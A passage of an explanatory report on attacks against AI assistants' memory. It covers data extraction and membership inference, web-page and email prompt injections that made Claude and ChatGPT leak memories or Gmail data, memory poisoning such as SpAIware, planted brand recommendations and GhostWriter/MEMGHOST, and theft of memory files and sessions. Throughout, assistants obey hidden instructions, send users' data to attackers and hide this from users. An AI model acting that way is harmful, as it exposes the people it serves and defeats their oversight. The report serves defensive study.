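MEXTRA's poor results suggest that newer models refuse many requests that worked on GPT-4o. The comparison is inexact because a bank account number looks more sensitive than an old shopping request, so a model may be less likely to reveal it.

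The April results also use a generous definition of success. The attack can produce a list of possible values, and Cui and colleagues count it as successful if the right one is among the first 20. The attacker needed between five and six guesses on average. A phone that locks after a few wrong passwords would stop some of these attackers, but someone looking for a home address could check each candidate without being locked out.

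Cui and colleagues think attackers could adapt the method to prompt injection. In their experiments, they sent requests directly to the models, so the results show how readily a model discloses a detail, but not how often an outsider could get such a request to someone else's assistant.

### Confirming that a record exists

An adversary who already suspects what is in the store can use membership inference to test whether a particular record is there, without extracting anything else. An employer might suspect that the nurse in the earlier examples has applied for a job at another hospital. If the assistant's memory contains "Applied for a post at St Mary's", confirming that record is enough to do harm. The same is true of a diagnosis, a pregnancy or a meeting with a divorce lawyer.

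*MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular record was in an agent's memory, using two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT. The attacker has the exact text of the possible record and can question the agent, but cannot open its memory. The researchers set the attack to wrongly report only 1% of the statements that were not in memory. At that setting, it detected between 45% and 91% of the records that were, depending on the memory system and the set of conversations. Attackers who could also see the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer detected between 56% and 92%.

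As with re-identification, a positive result is less reliable when few of the attacker's candidate statements are in the store. In one of the Mem0 tests, the attack detected 72% of stored records. At that rate, if only one of 100 candidates is in the store, a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right.

Some errors arise because an agent can guess a fact from related records. In one example, the memory contained a record that a credit card app sent out weekly offers, and the agent concluded that the user received offers through the app, though no record contained that fact. An attacker who took this answer as proof of such a record would be mistaken, even though the user may have received the offers.

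Keeping each account's memory separate also limits this attack, since a stranger would not be able to reach the victim's memory from their own account. Someone who can use the victim's account could usually open the memory page instead. The attack is therefore most relevant to agents that several people share, where users can ask questions but cannot read the records directly.

### How realistic the tests were

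None of these experiments extracted a real user's memories from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, although other researchers demonstrated attacks on commercial assistants in 2026. Cui and colleagues used current commercial models, but through the developer interface and with details they had supplied themselves. Chen and colleagues ran their agents on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model much weaker than those in leading assistants and possibly worse at keeping records private.

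Gao and colleagues ran the test closest to a commercial setting. They built agents on Dify and Coze, two platforms that companies use to make their own assistants, and connected them to Mem0, which separates users' records by ID. The attack extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the test records, and three of the six results were above 50%. The researchers used their own test data, so no real users were affected. So the attack can work when the attacker doesn't know the details of the agent's design, but the memory systems in ChatGPT and Claude may behave differently.

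The stores were also simpler than a real person's memory. Two hundred separate medical conversations cover many patients, while one person's records repeat the same job, family and illnesses. Repetition could make extraction less efficient, because the attacker would keep getting the same facts, but it could also let a small share of the records reveal most of what matters. Nobody has tested this on several years of one person's history.

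Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Lin and colleagues give the example of ADAM, another extraction attack, whose success rate is the share of attempts that recover at least one new record. An attack could have a 100% success rate by this measure and still extract only a small part of a large memory store.

### What existing defences did

Three of the four main studies tested defences against their own attacks. In the table, the figures for the tool attack are shares of the store, those for the April attack are shares of details recovered on the first try, and those for membership inference are shares of stored records detected.

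| Attack | Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool attack, 200 uses | A second model screens the tool's replies | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Tool attack, 200 uses | An instruction not to send private data | 80.0% | 32.5% |
| April attack on GPT-5.4 | IGNORE, a defence against prompt injection | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| April attack on GPT-5.4-mini | IGNORE | 60.5% | 34.8% |
| April attack on Qwen3.6-Plus | IGNORE | 35.0% | 3.2% |
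| Membership inference on Mem0 | An instruction not to reveal, confirm or deny memories | 72.1% | 68.9% |

All of these defences rely on a language model to recognise an attack or follow a rule, and their effect varied widely. The instruction that more than halved what the tool attack extracted is worth including because it adds almost no overhead. But losing a third of a medical history is still serious, and a similar instruction barely affected membership inference.

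Cui and colleagues also used a safety model to rate the risk of the attackers' requests. The average rating was about 11% for their own requests and about 94% for MEXTRA's. A filter tuned to MEXTRA would therefore miss most of their requests. They suggest checking the agent's output instead, but did not test this.

Wang and colleagues discussed defences against MEXTRA but did not test any. One was to remove identifying details before storing a record, which would protect users even if the attack succeeded but could make the records less useful to the agent.

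Gao and colleagues propose isolating memory by tool as well as by user. The software would sort records by sensitivity and give each tool access only to the kinds it needs. A weather service could receive the user's town but never a diagnosis, whatever instructions its replies contained. They have not tested this design, and it would help less with a tool for booking medical appointments, which legitimately needs some of the most sensitive records.

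## Memory sent out through ordinary tools: the 2026 findings on Claude and ChatGPT

In July 2026 the security researcher Ayush Paul extracted real memories from Claude. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) reports that a web page got Claude to disclose Paul's own name, employer and home town. Two months later, the security company Check Point showed that a ChatGPT session could pass a user's email to a stranger's account. Neither attack required a password or breaking into the memory store.

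### How a web page obtained facts from Claude's memory

At the time, Paul's Claude still used the older memory design, which included a daily summary in every new conversation. It could also search past conversations.

Paul considered the memory system secure and looked instead at the tool Claude uses to open web pages. The tool is read-only, so Claude can request a page but cannot post anything to it. A request still sends some information, because the site's owner can see which address each visitor asked for. An assistant that could open any address could be tricked into putting a user's secrets in the address.

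Anthropic had anticipated this. Claude could open an address only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The user had given it in a message.
- It appeared in the results of a web search.
- A page that Claude had already opened linked to it.

Ordinary software enforced these conditions, so an attacker could not get around them by persuading the model. When Paul asked Claude to open an address containing Paul's name, the request failed. The design had impressed Willison (2026) for this reason.

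The weakness was in the third condition, which allowed Claude to move around a site by following links. The software checked where an address had come from, but not what Claude's choice of address would disclose. The owner of a hostile site decides which links its pages contain, so an attacker could prepare the permitted addresses in advance and learn from which ones Claude opened.

Claude's caution made the attack harder but did not prevent it. Simple instructions worked unreliably, and Paul tried several cover stories that failed before one succeeded.

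The attack used only standard features, with no code execution, add-ons or experimental settings. The victim's Claude had to open the hostile page in a conversation where it could also use memory. The user saw a normal conversation, with no sign that any data had left. According to Willison, the site showed the hostile instructions only to Claude, so a user who opened it in a browser would not have seen them.

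Three facts are much less than a copy of the whole store, and a demonstration on one person's account does not show how often the attack would work on others. But they are unusually useful to an attacker. A home town is a common answer to a security question, and Paul also mentions impersonation and blackmail as possible uses of what Claude remembers. The name matters most, since the owner of a website usually doesn't know who is visiting. An attacker who has the name no longer needs the matching methods researchers developed for location traces and film ratings. The employer helps to distinguish the victim from other people with the same name.

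Paul reported the problem to Anthropic, which paid no bounty and replied that it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links in the pages it opens. Willison gives no date for the report or the fix, but the fix was in place by 15 July, six days after Paul's post. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account of Anthropic's reply. The change makes Claude less able to explore a site on its own. It only removes the route that the data took and does not make the model better at recognising hostile instructions.

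In August, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) described a repeat of the attack on a test agent. This time the attacker obtained an access key for an online service, which the researchers had placed in the agent's memory. They had also told the agent to follow instructions it found on web pages, so the attack's success is weak evidence of how a better-protected assistant would behave.

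The lab also warns that an agent might disclose something its memory does not state, such as a home city it worked out from the name of a programming event. The attacker would then not need to analyse stolen records, because the victim's assistant would already have made the inference.

### A shared service behind separate ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI also designed the system so that containers for different accounts could not communicate with each other. But code often depends on software packages written by other people, and OpenAI let all the containers download these from the same internal service.

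On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports that the containers could store data on the internal service as well as download from it. A container working for one account could leave data there for a container working for another. Cutting the containers off from the public internet did not block this route, because the data did not have to cross it.

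Data could travel in both directions, so an attacker could leave a task on the service for the victim's session to pick up. The session would carry out the task with the victim's permissions and leave the result for the attacker to collect.

First, the attacker had to get an instruction into one of the victim's conversations. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do so:

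- The victim pastes in a prompt that contains the instruction.
- The victim opens a shared conversation that already contains it.
- The victim uses a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up, with the instruction in its configuration.

After that, the victim only had to send an ordinary message. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered normally while also retrieving email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passing it to the attacker's session. The only visible sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the email, so the victim had no chance to refuse.

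The demonstration involved email, but other data was also at risk. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, an attacker could obtain at least what the user had shared in the chat, and each connected app added to this. Divya lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and chat history among the data that a session might expose. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) also mentions conversation history, though neither article specifies whether this means the current conversation or all past ones. Saved memories were probably also exposed, since ChatGPT receives them with the user's message.

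OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have the same weakness. Any service that several users' sessions can read from and write to could carry data between them, even if it wasn't meant to.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

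Memory isolation would not have stopped either attack, because the assistant read only the victim's data. Both attacks worked by misleading the model. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a different kind of ChatGPT flaw, which let an attacker run code in a victim's signed-in browser session.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) had already described the condition that the two attacks share. An attacker may be able to steal a user's data when one assistant has access to private data, is exposed to content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. This is possible because a model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in a web page or an email.

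Other attacks on the same two assistants fit this description. In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack that hid instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in an email. The agent searched the victim's inbox and sent what it found to the attacker's server, according to eSecurity Planet. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data* describes an attack by researchers at Oasis that began with a link. The link opened a Claude conversation with hidden instructions in a pre-filled message.

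| Attack | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul on Claude | Memory of past conversations | A web page | Requests for web pages |
| Check Point Research on ChatGPT | A connected Gmail account | A prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | An internal service shared between accounts |
| Radware on ChatGPT | A connected Gmail account | An email | A request to the attacker's server |
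| Oasis on Claude | Data from conversations | A message filled in by a link | Anthropic's own file service |

The last column varies the most. Two of the four routes ran through the AI company's own systems, so restricting which outside websites an assistant may visit would not have closed them.

Willison's 2025 article lists 14 similar cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Anthropic and OpenAI did the same in 2026. Such a fix stops the known attack, but a new tool may open another route. Broader limits on outgoing requests could also block routes that nobody has found yet.

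Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an assistant that meets all three conditions. Paul's failed attempts suggest that Claude was no longer quite so easy to trick by 2026. But an attacker can keep trying on their own account until something works, as Paul did, and only then use it on other people. According to eSecurity Planet, OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

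### What memory adds to one compromised conversation

An assistant without memory or connected apps can disclose only what is in the current conversation. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) reports an earlier flaw that let a single malicious prompt make ChatGPT send out the user's messages and uploaded files. Such a leak could be disastrous for someone who had just uploaded a medical report, but would do little harm to someone who had asked for a soup recipe.

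The person asking for a recipe has much more to lose when the assistant has memory. Suppose the nurse in the earlier examples asks an assistant to check a café's opening hours, and the assistant follows hostile instructions on the café's web page.

| What the assistant can use | What the attacker might obtain |
|---|---|
| The current conversation only | The nurse's interest in a café |
| Saved facts or a summary as well | The nurse's name, night shifts at the hospital and home town |
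| Past conversations as well | A discussion of a job application from several months ago |
| Connected apps as well | Emails, documents and appointments |

Memory therefore supplies the first of Willison's three conditions, access to private data, before the user types anything. Without memory, a new conversation about a café would contain nothing worth stealing, even if the assistant could read hostile pages and send requests. Being careful in that conversation doesn't help the nurse, who disclosed the sensitive facts long before the assistant read the hostile page.

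How much an attacker can reach depends on the form of memory. A summary that the software adds to every conversation is exposed to any hostile page the assistant reads. To get something from an old chat, the attacker must also make the assistant search for it, and Claude shows each search as a step. A user who knew what to look for might notice the search, but many people probably don't check the steps behind a routine answer.

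A single conversation may still expose only a small part of a large memory store. Paul obtained three facts. In the laboratory test by Gao and colleagues, a single use of the attacker's tool exposed a large share of the records only when the attack also left an instruction in memory. But even a small share of years of records could include a diagnosis or a debt, and the attacker can ask for the most useful facts first.

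Connected apps can expose more than memory does, as Check Point's Gmail demonstration showed. But an assistant's memory may include things the user told nobody else, which a mailbox is less likely to contain. A memory summary is also convenient for a thief because it already collects the main facts about the user from many conversations.

### Whether anyone has used these weaknesses

Neither attack has any known victims. The security blog Security Arsenal noted that nobody had reported real-world abuse of the Check Point finding. OpenAI fixed the earlier ChatGPT flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Tencent Zhuque Lab wrote that its "threat monitoring" had uncovered the attack on Claude, which might suggest real use, but the lab named no victims and described the technique Paul had published a month earlier.

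According to medianet, Check Point traced both its own finding and the separate compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to the internal service at OpenAI. Check Point said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise. medianet does not report that anyone took ChatGPT users' data in the incident.

The lack of known victims is only modest reassurance, because people would have had little chance of noticing either attack. The replies looked normal, and the label in ChatGPT was easy to miss. An employer's security team would have struggled too. Security Arsenal notes that the stolen data went to OpenAI's own web addresses, which most company networks allow, and that the attack left no malicious program on the victim's computer. Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to look for past misuse, since the requests passed through their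 systems.

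## False or hostile entries written into memory

Memory poisoning means getting false facts or hostile instructions stored in an assistant's memory. An attacker who can write to memory, rather than only read it, may get what the user shares later as well as what the user has already shared. The effect of an ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that a poisoned entry can influence every request that recalls it for as long as it stays in memory.

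Suppose that in March the nurse in the earlier examples asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page causes the assistant to save a hostile instruction in its memory. When the nurse asks the assistant about a blood test in June, the attacker might receive that question too, without having done anything since March.

### The 2024 demonstration on ChatGPT

The security researcher Johann Rehberger planted entries in ChatGPT's memory within weeks of the feature's launch. *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, described doing this through a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. Every instruction in the document became a separate memory, and a single attempt could create dozens. Web pages were less reliable because ChatGPT read the hostile page but at first refused to save anything, and Rehberger's workarounds succeeded only some of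 the time.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because outside content could add false memories or delete all the real ones.

In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, later published in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The victim used ChatGPT's Mac app to open a hostile website or document, which planted an instruction in memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent everything the victim typed, and every reply, to Rehberger's server, even in new conversations. The app sent the text in requests for an invisible image on that server. OpenAI had started checking such requests in December 2023, but at first only in the web version of ChatGPT.

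OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app blocked the route for sending data out but did not stop websites and documents from writing to memory. OpenAI said that prompt injection was "an area of ongoing research", according to CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*.

A planted entry can also do harm without leaking any data. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, one entry kept ChatGPT from working in any new chat until the user deleted that entry.

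### Companies that plant recommendations

By 2026, ordinary businesses were trying to write to assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a recommendation. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

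The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. A click opened the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message asked for a summary of the page but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive messages included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools let website owners add such buttons easily.

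Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance director who clicks one of these buttons on a blog. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and it strongly recommends the company behind the blog. Microsoft also worries that an assistant told to trust a site might also trust comments that strangers post there.

The 50 prompts show that companies tried this, but not how often they succeeded, because Microsoft did not count how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. It found that results differed between assistants and changed over time. In its own demonstration with a fictional website, a click added the site to an assistant's memory as a trusted source. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft's count of prompts covers links found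 in email, so it probably misses many buttons on websites.

### How often assistants store false entries and act on them

Two studies published in July 2026 measured how often an email could plant a false entry and how often that entry later changed what the assistant did. The two rates can differ greatly because an assistant may save an entry and never use it.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack called GhostWriter on an office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. They built a version of the assistant with each of five existing memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and ran each version on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini). Each assistant first built up memories from a simulated week of work. It then received one hostile email or invitation and, later, an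 ordinary request from its user. The researchers ran each of 16 scenarios five times.

The assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, as they tend to save every message they process. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite messages before saving them, ever stored less than 100% of it. After retrieving the entry, the assistants acted on it about 60% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL running on Llama. ExpeL treats memories as examples of past work, so it is less likely to accept a planted statement as fact.

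The GhostWriter tests used small, cheap models, with memory systems the researchers had adapted for office work. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included stronger models and tested assistants that people already run, mainly OpenClaw. For Anthropic's models, they built a similar assistant with the Claude Code software kit.

The MEMGHOST attack uses a single email that arrives among harmless ones. The attacker must know the victim has such an assistant, but cannot see how it responds or try again. The tests assume the email has passed any spam filter. In a later session, the user asks a question to which the false entry is relevant. The table gives shares of the same 56 test cases.

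| Model | Stored, scheduled inbox check | Acted on later | Stored, user asked for a check | Acted on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 71% | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 93% | 89% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95% | 82% | 98% | 86% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 86% | 96% | 86% |

The rates at which the assistant acted on false entries are high partly because of how the researchers chose their cases. They wrote 200 false entries, put each one directly into OpenClaw's memory and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. They trained the attack on 52 of these and tested it on the other 56. An attacker who could not check entries in advance would probably fail more often.

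Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write the attack emails by having it practise on an imitation assistant. Five simpler methods never got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to store a single entry. Sonnet 4.6 also resisted the trained attack better than Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may continue to get better at resisting it.

The paper's most surprising result is that Meta-SecAlign stored 49% of the false entries, even though its developers had trained it to ignore instructions in outside content. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model later acted on those entries. They also did not test the same model without this training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. The exact figure, 49.07%, matches 53 out of 108 cases, which suggests that the test included the 52 cases used to train the attack. If so, the result may be somewhat too high.

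### From a stored entry to later conversations

A stored entry affects a conversation only if the assistant retrieves it and then relies on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three steps for six models. They planted entries through documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. The chance that the whole attack works is

P = s × r × a,

where s is the chance that the assistant stores the entry, r is the chance that it retrieves a stored entry, and a is the chance that it acts on a retrieved one. When the entry was meant to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 take an action, such as handling a file differently, these were 6.5%, 94% and 60% for a related request. Multiplied together, they give about 4%. Claude was therefore protected mainly by refusing to store such entries, since it often acted on those it retrieved.

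Other models were much more vulnerable. The researchers estimated that, with related requests, the whole attack would succeed 3% to 66% of the time for entries about actions and 41% to 74% of the time for entries about the user's preferences or beliefs, depending on the model.

The models acted on a retrieved entry containing a planted preference or belief 42% to 85% of the time when the later conversation was on a related subject, but at most 6% of the time when it was not. An entry that promotes a brand of drinks is therefore likely to affect shopping advice but not tax advice. An instruction to copy every message to an attacker is more dangerous because it is meant to apply to every subject.

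Even an entry that often fails can do damage over time. Suppose it changes 40% of the conversations on a related subject, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that it changes at least one of five is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

A model that ignores an entry once may be more likely to ignore it again, which would make the true figure lower. Zhang and colleagues did not test how entries survive weeks of continuous use, during which an assistant may rewrite or merge its memories. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of agent tests spanning many sessions, found that a single poisoned item could influence later sessions, though the effect varied substantially between memory systems.

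Commercial assistants can store planted entries too. Pulipaka and colleagues tried attacks that had worked in their experiments by hand on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false entry in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Untested attacks would succeed less often, because the researchers chose ones that had already worked.

### Steering advice and leaking data

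A memory entry can steer advice through the assistant's reply alone, but an entry that leaks data usually also needs a way to send the data out, as the one-off leaks through ordinary tools did. A company that closes such a route can stop the leak without stopping the bad advice. After OpenAI's 2024 fix, for example, a website could still plant a false fact that changed ChatGPT's answers.

The evidence for the two kinds of poisoning also differs. Microsoft found that companies are trying to steer assistants' advice through memory entries, and laboratory tests show that assistants often follow such entries. The evidence for leaks from commercial assistants comes from researchers' demonstrations, which prove that the attack can work but don't measure how often it succeeds across many users.

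Rehberger's demonstration was the first of several. In December 2024, the security company Tenable reported to OpenAI that hostile comments on popular websites could make ChatGPT save memories and reveal them when a user asked it to summarise the page. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* said that OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix. Tenable's *HackedGPT* later described seven weaknesses, some of which could expose users' memories. OpenAI had addressed some of the seven, according to a report reposted by OpenText Cybersecurity.

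Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a more recent attack that closely resembles Rehberger's. The victim shared a file with ChatGPT that caused it to save the attacker's instructions to its memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each later question. In the demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that entries promoting a product were among the easiest to plant in memory, while those designed to send data out were among the harder ones. A model may treat copying a user's files to a stranger as suspicious, but a favourite brand as an ordinary detail to remember.

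Once stored, however, such instructions can be very effective. In the GhostWriter tests, covert leaks were among the attacks that assistants acted on most often when the email gave a direct order. Those assistants stored nearly everything, so they were unlikely to reject the order at the storage step.

A false fact can also cause a leak without any instruction to send data. In the main example from Torres et al., an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Nothing about the request looks unusual, because the user did ask for an email.

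### Whether users notice false entries

Companies argue that users can protect themselves because they can see and edit what an assistant remembers. Microsoft lists this ability among Copilot's protections and advises people to delete entries they don't recognise. In 2024, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, and Rehberger recommended clicking it to see what had changed. A user who does this can catch a false entry before it causes harm.

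*What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that memory controls depend on users to notice bad entries and repair them one at a time. There is little evidence that people do this reliably. Microsoft writes that even users who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it". *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues on ChatGPT's memory feature, in which most users found that it had kept things they did not expect.

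These studies examined genuine memories, and none tested whether people could find a planted one. But if real entries often surprise users, a false one will be harder to spot. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT created nearly all of its saved memories without being asked. Unfamiliar entries are therefore normal, and one that names a trusted website might look like a preference the assistant had inferred.

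A memory page also doesn't show which stored entries the assistant used for a particular answer. *Causal Memory Policy* reports that in one standard test, a system never retrieved 54% of the memories it needed. So someone who receives a suspicious recommendation may be unable to tell which entry caused it, or whether any did.

Zhang and colleagues tested a more direct approach, in which the user asks the assistant to report what it checked and did. They counted an attack as fully successful if the assistant stored the false entry, gave no sign of it in its reply and later acted on it. On OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, the request reduced the share of fully successful attacks from 75% to 2%.

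Most of this improvement came from the assistant's replies, which now revealed the attack. OpenClaw still stored 68% of the false entries and later acted on 48%. The user would have to read the reply, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a reply revealed the attack, so they did not measure how often a person would notice. Asking for approval before saving an entry would at least give the user a chance to reject it.

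A user who isn't present is even less likely to notice the attack. When OpenClaw checked the inbox on a schedule, GPT-5.4 gave no visible sign of the attack in any of the 56 cases. During such checks, the assistant might not message the user unless it finds something urgent.

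## Theft, hijacked accounts and the sale of stored conversations

Prompt injection and memory poisoning work only if the model follows an attacker's instructions. Someone who copies the files on a user's computer, gets into the user's account or buys the company that runs the service can obtain all the stored data without deceiving a model. Training models to resist hostile instructions does not prevent this. Cases of all three became public in 2026.

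### Memory files copied from a computer

An infostealer is malicious software that copies passwords, login data and other valuable files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. In February 2026 the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock reported that one had taken the files of a person who used OpenClaw, the assistant that people run on their own machines. The stolen files included:

- a settings file with the victim's email address and a token, a secret string that lets a program connect to the assistant
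- the private key that the victim's device uses to prove its identity to OpenClaw
- the assistant's standing instructions, in a file called soul.md
- memory files, including the one named MEMORY.md.

Hudson Rock saw that the thief had the memory files but only presumed what was in them. It wrote that they "likely" contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, based on an instruction in soul.md for the assistant to be "bold" about reading and organising things. This is a sensible guess for someone who had used the assistant heavily, but a new user's memory files might contain very little.

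Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have used since 2018. The malware had no component designed for OpenClaw, which first appeared in 2025. It searched for certain file types and folder names, and Hudson Rock thinks it took the assistant's files by accident while looking for ordinary passwords and keys.

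The token and the private key could be more useful to a thief than the memory files, which show only what the assistant had saved up to that day. A thief with the token could connect to the victim's assistant if the computer running it accepts connections from the internet. The security company SecurityScorecard had found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed online. The private key might let a thief pose as the victim's device and reach cloud services linked to it. Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had done either.

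Hudson Rock expected criminals to build tools specifically for stealing assistants' files, and some have started to. Newer infostealers search for AI companies' access keys and for the settings files of AI tools, according to Okta's *signing in without actually signing in*. Okta, which sells login security, says such keys are easy to sell because the buyer can run AI models at the victim's expense. A stranger's notes about meals and meetings are harder to sell, so memory files may remain a by-product of these thefts for some time.

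### Stolen logins to Claude accounts

In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed Claude users whose logins criminals had stolen with infostealers. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) explains why two-factor authentication did not protect them. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user signed in. A second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, protects only the login itself, so someone who copies the cookie afterwards never has to enter the code.

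The malware was again general-purpose. Anthropic named five programs that infected Windows computers, including Vidar, and one that infected a small number of Macs. Anthropic had no reason to think the malware had anything to do with Claude, and one victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

Kovacs's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* reports that Anthropic believes someone extracted the Claude sessions from a larger set of stolen data and used up the victims' paid allowances. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded the unauthorised charges it found.

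Neither Zorz nor Kovacs reports whether the attackers read any conversations. The attackers could have, because anyone using a stolen session is effectively logged in, as Okta points out. People who wanted free use of Claude had little reason to read a stranger's chats, so most victims probably lost only part of their usage allowance. But Anthropic can only infer the motive, and signing a user out doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied.

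Victims' only clue was that their usage limits seemed to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. An intruder who only read the chats would not have caused this. The theft could also have happened long before the warning. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling users that a computer was probably infected and "may have been for some time".

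Okta's research gives some idea of how common such thefts are, which Anthropic's emails do not show. Criminals publish some of their stolen data for free to attract subscribers, and Okta analysed a batch that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries.

| Company | Computers with a stolen login token | Tokens | Not yet expired |
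|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Character.AI | 34 | 38 | 31 |

About 7% of the computers had a token for an Anthropic account, though most of these tokens had expired. OpenAI uses a different kind of token, and Okta found 2,937 of that kind, most of them from OpenAI.

The Google and Microsoft figures cover all of each company's services, so they don't show how many victims used Gemini or Copilot. Gemini users have more to lose from a stolen Google login, since it may open both the assistant's memory and the mailbox it draws on. A stolen token can stop working before it expires, for example if the company notices the theft and ends the session.

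A stolen token can identify its owner even after it expires. Okta found that 17.7% of another large set of tokens contained a readable name, email address or phone number.

The most promising technical fix ties each login to one device, so that a copied token does not work anywhere else. Chrome has supported this on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website also has to add support. Without that protection, an infostealer that is still running can steal a victim's new login too, so Anthropic told victims to remove the malware before doing anything else.

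### Malicious versions of memory software

Instead of writing their own memory system, developers can install one that somebody else maintains, such as MemOS, MemTensor's open-source software for AI agents. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), written for the security company Socket, reports that attackers published malicious versions of two MemTensor packages on 23 September 2026. One was a plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemTensor's memory service. The other, MemoryOS, was for Python programs.

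The attackers had obtained MemTensor's publishing credentials from its automated release process, so the malicious versions looked like normal updates to anyone installing the software.

The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) draws on reports from four security companies. The targets it lists are all credentials, not stored memories. They include passwords and keys for cloud services, code repositories and the registries where developers publish software.

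In the OpenClaw plugin, the malware started whenever the assistant recalled something from memory, and the plugin passed it the text of the user's request. That text could have included a question about a blood test, for example. The Hacker News does not report that the malware sent such text to the attackers. But the plugin fetches and saves memories, so anyone who controls its code is well placed to read them.

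The damage seems to have been limited. In the Russian-language report *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, Antipov (2026) wrote that the malicious versions were gone by 28 September. The program could copy itself into other packages, but researchers had not confirmed any spread beyond the first two. Antipov also wrote that some developers might have missed the program because it ran when the software was in use, whereas many security checks examine the installation.

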